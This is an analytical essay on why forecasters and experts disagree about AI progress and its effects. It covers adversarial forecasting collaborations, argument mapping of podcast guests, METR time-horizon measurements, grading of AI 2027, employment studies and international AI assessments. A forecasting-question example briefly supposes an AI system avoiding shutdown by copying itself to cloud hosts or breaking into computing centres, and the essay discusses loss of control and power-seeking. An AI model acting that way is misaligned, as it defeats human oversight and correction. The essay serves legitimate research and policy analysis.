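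The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about whether researchers could make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes for both groups. A much better crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds, perhaps because participants assumed that people they trust would do so only in response to surprising news.

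These scores depend on how the institute worded the questions. For example, an AI system might "avoid being shut down" by paying several cloud companies to host copies of it, or by breaking into secure computing centres, which is far harder. Someone may also think of a better crux than any of the 250. Rosenberg and colleagues knew of no earlier project that had scored AI questions this way, so it is hard to say whether 5% is unusually low.

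### Agreement over a thousand years

Both groups expected AI to outperform people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median sceptic put the chance of this at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that they disagreed about effects rather than capability, because "by 2100" is only a deadline. A sceptic who expects such AI in 2090 and a concerned participant who expects it in 2035 can give the same answer, although the sceptic's forecast leaves only ten years for a catastrophe before 2100. Some sceptics also thought that AI would need strong physical abilities to do great harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

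Rosenberg and colleagues list four main sources of the disagreement. One is how long it will take AI to far surpass people in every relevant field, which is a question about capability. Another is how well society will respond to the danger, which is a question about effects. The other two are harder to classify. How often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction is less about their capabilities than about their aims, and how hard it would be to kill everyone depends on people as well as on the AI.

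The institute also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median forecasts were still 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics, so the sceptics' low forecasts of extinction did not depend only on a few people surviving in remote places.

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms: extinction, a halving of the population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The concerned participants put most of their probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly. If a sceptic spread 30% perfectly evenly over the thousand years, only about 2% would fall before 2100. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about when AI will do great harm rather than whether it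 will.

Forecasts over a thousand years are weak evidence, however. Most research on forecasters' accuracy covers two years or less, and many participants stressed how unsure they were. Two people can also give similar totals while one is thinking mostly of extinction and the other mostly of widespread misery.

The groups differed even more about when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. These dates may reflect more than beliefs about AI's power, because respondents also had to decide whether AI counts as the main force if people willingly follow the advice of AI systems that serve them well.

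Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to differences in general outlook. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and expected a more intelligent species to be as dangerous to us. This group was also more willing to trust arguments with many steps.

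People who disagreed about the forecasts might still have been able to agree about policy. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

### Taking apart what podcast guests say

Adversarial collaborations take months and need willing opponents. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, instead used language models to compare people who may never have met. They worked from transcripts of 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast released between April 2018 and March 2026. The podcast is a series of long interviews that often deal with AI.

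Two models summarise what each guest said about AI's effects, then break the summary into conclusions and the premises that support them. A third model compares their work and decides on the final version. The models sort premises into five types:

- factual: something is or was the case
- forecast: something will happen
- causal: one thing leads to another
- evaluative: something is good or bad
- definitional: what a word or category covers

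Speakers often leave out premises, so the models also add the ones an argument needs to make sense. About three-quarters of the 1,943 conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise.

The models then pair every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and check whether one person could hold both. If one person couldn't, they look for the premises that clash and label each clash by type. They also separate root disagreements from others that would disappear if the speakers settled a root disagreement.

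In one pair, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks that developers can manage catastrophic risks as they arise, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can control superintelligent AI permanently. The models found seven disagreements between them, which stem from only three underlying questions: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether the past success of countermeasures is evidence about a mistake that allows no second chance. Only the disagreement about gradual improvement is mainly about capability.

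One pair, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, agree that AI will eliminate jobs but disagree about whether the gains will be widely shared and whether displaced workers will recover without government help. They also disagree about values, including whether a change that benefits people on average calls for urgent action to help those it harms.

The table gives each premise type's percentage of root disagreements, followed by its percentage of all premises. If people disagreed equally often about every type of premise, the two figures would match.

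| Type | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1 / 28.6 | 37.8 / 29.0 | 42.3 / 24.0 |
| Forecast | 25.7 / 10.7 | 47.8 / 18.9 | 10.7 / 12.1 |
| Factual | 19.0 / 38.6 | 7.5 / 33.8 | 6.9 / 34.2 |
| Evaluative | 11.1 / 16.6 | 6.7 / 15.8 | 33.4 / 25.6 |

Disagreements about causes are the most common type in the debates about existential risk and relationships, while disagreements about forecasts are the most common in the debate about jobs. Speakers rarely disagree about current facts. Values matter more in the debate about relationships than in the others, because people disagree about whether friendship with a machine can be real friendship. However, the figure for value disagreements in that debate includes some that are not root disagreements, and the sample is too small to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

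These categories do not separate claims about capability from claims about effects. "Superintelligence will arrive gradually" and "new jobs will replace the old ones" are both forecasts, but only the first is about capability. In the arguments about jobs, optimists most often said that automation moves people into better work, and many added that new jobs have always made up for lost ones. Some pessimists replied that this pattern will break because AI can now do mental work. That reply uses a claim about capability to support a claim about effects.

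Many optimists and pessimists about jobs also do not contradict each other. The models classified 82% of the opposed pairs on existential risk as incompatible, but only 37% of those on jobs. For example, someone can believe that AI will both create many new jobs and widen inequality.

The extraction of arguments seems fairly reliable. Two doctoral students checked 200 chains of reasoning against the summaries, found nothing invented, and fully accepted 196. In an earlier version, one or both were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains. They used the same 30 summaries both times. They did not check how the models identified and labelled disagreements, the step that produces the main results.

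The only evidence of that step's reliability is the agreement between the two models. They found the same clash in 69–74% of cases, depending on the debate, and when they did, they gave it the same label 83–87% of the time. Errors of this size are unlikely to hide the large shortage of factual disagreements, but they could change smaller differences. Models with similar training may also make the same mistakes.

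The interviews also span eight years. The models would count different forecasts from a 2018 guest and a 2026 guest as a disagreement, even if the two would have agreed had they been interviewed on the same day. This could exaggerate the importance of forecasts. Guests on a popular podcast are also often trying to persuade listeners, so the reasons they give may not be the ones that convinced them. Koçak and colleagues say they study only the reasoning people express.

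They also cite the adversarial collaboration as independent evidence that disagreements about AI risk are not mainly moral. This evidence is weak because the institute asked participants for probabilities, which gave them little opportunity to express moral disagreement.

### RAND's three cruxes

Sarma and colleagues took a third approach and worked out three main cruxes from published arguments: whether larger versions of current systems can reach AGI, how quickly AGI would transform the economy and society (the diffusion crux), and how quickly AI would improve after reaching human level (the takeoff crux).

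Two of these cruxes are about capability, and the diffusion crux combines adoption with effect. Capability therefore has a large role in the list, but that is to be expected in a report about when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues did not ask forecasters which crux would change their minds.

The takeoff crux is about how fast AI will improve, a disagreement that the survey of economists could have missed because it described AI only up to 2030. Some writers expect gradual improvement, with each advance visible before the next. Others expect AI that does AI research to make years of progress in months, perhaps inside a company before customers see any of it. A third group thinks that shortages of hardware, data or new ideas would keep progress slow even if AI did the research.

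Even a "slow" takeoff can involve rapid growth. The researcher Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, roughly what Korinek forecasts for an economy with AGI.

Sarma and colleagues also describe the evidence that could settle each crux. For capability, the evidence is how well systems that cost $10 billion or more to train handle unfamiliar problems. For takeoff, it is the share of AI research that AI does. However, AI companies hold most of that data, and more automation may be needed just to keep progress at its current pace. The diffusion crux is the hardest to settle because rapid adoption without a visible rise in national productivity could mean either that AI is spreading slowly where it matters or that large gains are still on the way.

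### Metaphors and the shape of progress

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, doubt that technical evidence can settle much of this disagreement. They divide participants in the debate into "transformationalists", who think AGI is coming and will transform society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Strong transformationalists consider this inevitable, while weak ones consider it only likely. Strong skeptics think long-run predictions are worthless or a distraction, while weak ones make such predictions but expect slower change.

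Fisher and Severini argue that the camps are divided less by technical knowledge than by heuristics, metaphors and "folk theories" of how technology develops. They say everyone in the debate has to take a position, openly or not, on whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can predict, and whether technological progress speeds up, stays steady or stalls. In their view, science cannot prove any of the answers.

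The best example is a long argument between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the researcher Theodore Modis, who supplied much of Kurzweil's data. Kurzweil sees exponential growth leading to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the 2040s, while Modis sees the middle of an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. The early part of an S-curve looks almost the same as an exponential. In the standard S-curve, something that has reached 5% of its ceiling is still growing at 95% of its original rate. Nobody can therefore tell from early data who is right, and people rely on the comparison they prefer. Modis's own preference misled him in the early 2000s, when he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%. In the United States it has since reached about 92%.

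This account of arguments about the distant future is plausible, but Fisher and Severini support it by interpreting well-known writers, many of whom wrote decades ago. They do not test whether people with more technical knowledge agree more. Their account also applies less to the next few years, when researchers can measure whether AI systems are still improving.

It does suggest a problem with asking whether capability or effect explains more of the disagreement, because one outlook could produce disagreement about both. Someone who thinks the world changes slowly will probably expect both slower progress in AI and smaller effects from it. But that outlook cannot explain everything, since the economists on the LEAP panel expected faster progress than those in the main survey and yet did not expect more growth.

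### What the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* camps agree on

Writers from these two camps, who disagree publicly, exchanged views more directly in a joint article in Asterisk. In it, even the *AI 2027* side accepted that AI might still be unable to book flights reliably at the end of 2029.

This agreement makes flight booking a poor crux, because seeing a failure that neither camp would find very surprising would do little to bring their views together. A better question would test their main disagreement. One example is whether an AI system that has learned only inside an AI company can do a job well in an organisation it has never encountered. If it could, this would count against *AI as Normal Technology*, and if it needed years of trial and error with customers, this would count against *AI 2027*.

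## How earlier forecasts turned out

Arguing with opponents changed few forecasters' minds, but seeing results may change more, because some forecasts from 2022 to 2025 can now be checked. Most of the AI forecasts that have resolved concern capability. AI systems have improved on tests faster than most forecasters expected, and the dispute is now about how well those tests measure the ability to do real work.

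### Forecasts of test scores

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 subject experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The sceptics in the later adversarial collaboration came from this tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 172 questions that have outcomes. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened in AI.

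| Outcome | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI, and superforecasters did so by more. Anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all four results, so the misses are closer to one large error than to four independent ones. Both groups were too optimistic about another technology, hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Superforecasters expected it to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

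The tournament gives little reason to put more trust in the experts' greater worry about AI. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than assuming that nothing would change. People with accurate short-run forecasts were no more or less worried about existential risk than the rest.

A few years later, forecasters who followed AI closely predicted AI test scores much more accurately. Epoch AI examined forecasts for the end of 2025 by 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals. Half of the group expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

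| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
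| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters got most of the test scores about right, but underestimated revenue by half and expected far more public concern than there was. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. If they had known that the companies were already earning $6.4 billion a year, and had assumed that revenue would triple, they would have forecast $19.2 billion, which is still much too low.

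People who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than people who expected it later. Someone can expect HLMI later because she expects slow progress on tests, or because she thinks tests are a poor guide to progress towards HLMI. Epoch AI identifies disagreement about how well tests track progress as a crucial difference between Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades. Good test results therefore give Erdil little reason to change his mind.

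Most of the LEAP forecasts described earlier are for 2030 or later, so they have no outcome yet. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened. They gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 0.65. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. The best system on SWE-bench Verified scored 74.5% in mid-2025, below the 85% predicted in the scenario.

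The overall figure depends on the averaging method. The fifteen individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had also dropped some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores, where actual results had fallen behind, so the rise does not necessarily show that progress sped up. They concede that the scenario was wrong to predict that China would have merged its AI projects by then, and that their largest error was expecting AI to get much more public attention than it did. As of late November, the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, had not published a newer grading.

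They calculate that an "automated coder" would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. They define this as AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in early 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

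The authors graded their own predictions, though they published their workings. A bigger limitation is that the graded predictions come from the least controversial part of the scenario. Someone could have made many of them just by extending the trends of early 2025. The claims on which *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* disagree, about AI automating research and then transforming the economy, concern 2027 and later.

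### What AI systems could do in late 2026

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR times people on a set of tasks, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time that a person needs, h is the length at which the system succeeds half the time, and b measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

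Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in spring 2026, had a time horizon of about 16 hours at 50% success. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), puts its horizon at 80% success at about 4 hours. If success falls along a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, those two values imply a horizon of about ten minutes at 99% success. This supports Marcus's complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that nobody can judge reliable performance from a 50% success rate.

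The ten-minute figure is only an extrapolation, however. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short. Even the 80% figure is not an independent measurement, because it comes from a two-parameter curve that cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately. As a result, METR (2026) notes, a model that gets better at long tasks can end up with a *lower* 80% horizon.

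METR also ran out of hard tasks. It considered time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had when it tested Mythos. On 20 November 2026, it published results from a larger set with much longer and more open-ended tasks in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which credits the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months.

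AI systems did worse at work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had systems design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The choice of tasks affects both the level and the trend of measured time horizons. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, and the estimated time horizon for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the model had not changed.

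Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows a similar trend. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, including this index, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The best score has recently risen by about 14 points a year. Naam's rule of thumb equates a five-point rise with a doubling of the 80% horizon, which implies a doubling about every four months. The index and METR's original tasks both rely heavily on answers that a computer can check, so their agreement is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

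### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

METR also spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. It concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check this. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR, however, is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

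In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz interprets the result as several months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI.) In that scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. If AI supplied 80% of a doubling in speed, it made progress about 1.8 times as fast, which is close to the scenario's schedule. METR's range is too wide to show whether Anthropic is ahead of or behind that schedule.

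By another measure, AI progress is well behind the scenario. A central version of the scenario's forecast has an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of one working week is presumably a 50% horizon. If its 80% horizon is a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, as it was for Mythos, its 80% horizon is only about ten hours.

### Tests and real research

Naam argues that charts of this kind greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. From data OpenAI and Google published about their own research, he estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure allows for unclear instructions and broken tools. The task lengths estimated from the Capabilities Index are 33 times his OpenAI figure and 41 times his Google figure.

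Part of this gap comes from whose time is measured. METR counts the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and Naam accepts that a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. If a factor of ten applied, the gap at OpenAI would shrink from 33-fold to about 3.3-fold. The remaining gap would be less than two doublings, or about six months of progress at METR's rate.

The gap also looks smaller at a lower success rate. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), as summarised by the Russian site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Their 50% horizon was therefore probably two or three hours, and a 40-hour week is about 16 times as long. Applying the same factor of ten for familiarity would remove most of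 that difference too.

Naam's more important claim is that AI is improving much more slowly at real work than on tests. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far less between June and October than METR's trend implies. But agents' success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. In March, they had succeeded on 23% of tasks half as long, so the horizon at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. These figures don't show whether it nearly quadrupled, as METR's rate implies.

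OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents as the agents improved. If they now give them harder work, the success rates understate progress. The mix of tasks greatly affects the overall success rate, because agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time when writing code for the systems that run finished models.

Naam is right that a test horizon should not be read as the length of job an employer can safely hand over to AI. His data are less convincing as evidence that progress is slow. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania uses Naam's chart against a critic who had extrapolated such trends to very early dates for AGI. The chart weakens that extrapolation, but it is consistent with a forecast that AI's performance on real work will trail its test results by a year or two.

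Because of this dispute, two respondents to the survey of economists could agree on every published measurement and still disagree about how close its moderate scenario for 2030 is. In that scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that takes up to five days, and Karger and colleagues required it to be as reliable as people. Someone who relies on METR's estimate of a working week might think that AI had nearly reached this level four years early, but OpenAI's own agents fail at most tasks that take a few hours.

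### Adoption and employment

Generative AI reached 53% adoption within three years, faster than personal computers or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). Revenue has grown even faster than use. Lifland and colleagues find that the leading company's revenue has risen tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Capabilities Index. Revenue shows that customers expect AI to be worth paying for, but it doesn't measure how much more they produce with it.

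Studies of AI's effect on employment disagree. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, based on US payroll records. They found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, while older workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records up to 2024. They found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1%.

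The two results conflict less than they seem to. If workers aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of an occupation, a 13% fall in their employment lowers the occupation's total by about 1%, which could easily be missed in an average over all ages. The Danish data also end earlier, and employers in the two countries may have responded differently. The American study compares workers within the same firms, which controls for shocks to a whole company, but young workers may still have lost jobs for other reasons, such as the end of the hiring boom in technology. Neither study contradicts McCrory's view that AI had not materially raised US unemployment by July 2026.

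Both sides therefore have evidence for their view. People who expect upheaval cite test scores and revenue, which beat most forecasts, while those who expect slow change cite employment and output, where any effect so far is small or confined to particular groups.

### One observation with two explanations

Narayanan observes that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. These companies release software somewhat faster, but it is unclear whether users are better off.

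One explanation is slow adoption. On this view, the AI is already good enough, and the gains will come as companies reorganise. Suppose writing code took 30% of the work of making a product, and AI now does it instantly. If everything else stays the same, output can rise by at most 43% (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). The company gains more only when it changes how it tests software, approves releases and decides what to build, much as factories had to rearrange their machines to benefit from electric motors.

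The other explanation is that AI is not yet capable enough. The remaining 70% may consist mostly of judgement, such as noticing that a customer has asked for the wrong feature or that a quick fix will cause trouble in two years. If AI cannot do this reliably, reorganisation will not help much, and the company will have to wait for better AI. Narayanan himself expects people to keep the work that nobody can specify well enough to delegate.

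Total output looks the same whether slow adoption or the AI's own limits are holding companies back. A new company that builds its whole process around today's AI would be more informative. If it produces far more per person than established rivals, slow adoption was holding them back. If it doesn't, the limit is probably the AI. OpenAI is close to such a case. In October, the median researcher there used about $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and more than two-thirds ran at least four at once. Yet OpenAI's specialists credited people with most of the key ideas behind its newest models. Since OpenAI already uses AI so heavily, this suggests a limit on what AI can do, at least for choosing research ideas.

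### Observations that would separate the camps

The table lists results that should differ depending on which camp is right. The October 2027 figure assumes that OpenAI's 16 minutes double every four months.

| Date | Observation | If the fast forecasts are right | If the slow forecasts are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 80% horizon on METR's kind of coding task | About three working weeks | Hours |
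| October 2027 | 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks | About two hours | Well under an hour |
| Late 2027 | Pace of improvement at Anthropic | At least twice the 2024–25 pace | Back towards the earlier pace |
| Mid-2027 to early 2028 | A leading AI company would sooner lose its programmers than its AI | Yes | No |
| May 2030 | US unemployment | 10–20%, as Amodei warned | Little change due to AI |

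Only the last row is about an effect on the economy. If AI passes all the earlier tests and unemployment hardly moves, the forecasters who expected capable AI but modest effects will have been right.

For some questions with a deadline, only a yes would be strong evidence about which group forecast better. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, but otherwise it will favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91.

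Sarma and colleagues advise governments to choose such triggers in advance. They suggest revising any plan that assumes AGI will arrive late once AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or once it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The conflict between METR's test results and Naam's data shows that such a trigger needs to specify a success rate, whose tasks count and who checks the work. Otherwise, officials could spend months arguing about whether AI has already met it.

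## How scientific assessments of AI report disagreement

In a scientific assessment, appointed experts review the published evidence for policymakers. Three assessments on AI appeared in 2026: an edition of the International AI Safety Report in February, the preliminary report of a new United Nations panel in July, and the third report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) in November.

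Officials need to learn from a scientific assessment who disagrees, which step between AI's capabilities and its effects they disagree about, how strongly they disagree, and what evidence would settle the question. For example, an assessment could include the finding from a survey by Karger and colleagues that, among economists who all assumed rapid AI progress, the middle half forecast annual growth of between 2.9% and 4.5% for 2030. This is much more useful than a statement that experts disagree about AI's effect on the economy, because it identifies the group, the step and the size of the disagreement, though not the evidence that would settle it.

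### Who writes and pays for them

Governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI. The UK government commissioned it and provides a secretariat through its AI Security Institute, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the chair, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, has ultimate responsibility for the report and writes it with a team of more than 30 people. An Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations comments on a full draft, as do senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. The writers take up the comments they consider appropriate, so governments cannot block a passage they object to.

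States have more say over who writes the UN's assessment. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and member states appointed its members from the Secretary-General's shortlist, as Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) explain in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The 40 members serve three-year terms and are independent of any government or company, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. L'Express's *Rapport de l'ONU sur l'IA* adds that the panel must report every year. Bengio co-chairs it with the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa.

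AI100 began in 2014 and belongs to the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) describes a panel of 12 led by Oxford professor Michael Wooldridge. The panel answers 12 standing questions about AI and compares its answers with those of the previous panel (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*).

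| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | AI100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments at the 2023 summit | UN General Assembly | Stanford University project |
| Authors | Chair and more than 30 writers | 40 members appointed by states | Panel of 12 |
| Money and support | UK government | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund | Stanford institute |
| Scope | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI | AI's development and its effects on society |
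| Frequency | Yearly, plus short updates | Yearly, plus briefs on single topics | Every five years |

### How the Safety Report's account of disagreement has changed

The series began with an interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), which 75 experts produced in six months. They wrote in its summary that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Some thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. The contributors said they disagreed mainly about whether rapid progress would require new breakthroughs or just larger models and refinements of existing techniques.

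The interim report also briefly explains why experts differ about AI's risks. It attributes the disagreement often to different expectations about what society will do to limit the risks, how well those measures will work, and how fast AI will improve. Only the last is about capability. The list resembles the one Rosenberg and colleagues drew up after their adversarial collaboration, but the interim report includes no measure of how much each expectation matters.

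For the interim report, Bengio and the secretariat tried to bring the advisory panel to a consensus. Members who still objected to the near-final draft could have their objections printed in a section called "Differing views". Only Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, did so. He found the tone excessively negative and worried that readers would think the outlook bleak whatever anyone did. He also asked for future editions to cover AI's effects on education and democracy, and the use of human rights assessments.

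These were objections to tone and scope, and no panel member recorded a different forecast. That is weak evidence that the contributors agreed, because only the advisory panel could use the procedure. Neither Narayanan, a senior adviser who expects slow change, nor Besiroglu, one of the writers, who takes explosive growth seriously, could record a dissent in that section.

The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises the report's focus on technical ways to reduce risk, and argues that a reliable system is not necessarily a safe one. This focus also limits which disagreements the report includes. For example, a chapter on technical safeguards is unlikely to cover a dispute between experts who agree about a model's failure rate but disagree about whether hospitals will catch its mistakes.

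Two updates followed that autumn. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025), covered new capabilities and what they meant for biological risks, cyber security and human oversight. The second was about managing risk, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", those that arise from the most capable systems. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. It added headings to every section for recent developments, evidence gaps and challenges for policymakers, but its table of contents no longer lists a section for differing views.

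Bengio kept companies out of the process in 2024 to avoid conflicts of interest, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 edition. The United States had a Commerce Department official on the 2024 advisory panel but is not among the 29 countries listed for 2026. US institutions produced 59 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025, according to the UN panel's count reported in *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI* (Phillips, 2026).

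The next table compares what a reader of each executive summary learns about three disputed questions.

| Question | May 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress | Some experts think a slowdown by far most likely; others think extremely rapid progress possible or likely | Progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically |
| Loss of control over AI | Experts disagree about how plausible it is, when it might happen and how hard it would be to prevent | Current systems cannot cause it, but are improving in relevant abilities |
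| Jobs | Many economists expect new jobs to offset losses, possibly completely | Some economists expect new jobs to offset losses; others expect automation to reduce employment and wages |

The 2026 summary describes the disagreement about jobs better than the 2024 one, because it presents both positions. It is less informative about the pace of progress. The 2024 wording suggests that experts were divided, somewhat like the split panel of economists imagined earlier, while the 2026 wording suggests that they were all unsure, somewhat like the other panel. An official who reads only the 2026 summary also won't learn that experts have disagreed about loss of control.

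### Four scenarios for 2030

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that there is "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely". They illustrate the range with four OECD scenarios, all of which they consider plausible.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does many tasks that take people hours, but makes things up and needs a lot of checking | Aircraft speed, which levelled off around 1960 |
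| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can operate a computer and correct some of its own mistakes | Antibiotics, after the easy discoveries of the 1940s to 1960s |
| Progress continues | Completes many professional computer-based tasks that take people a month, under high-level direction | Fifty years of steady growth in the power of computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at mental work, and learns new skills on the job | DNA sequencing, which improved faster and faster from 2000 to 2020 |

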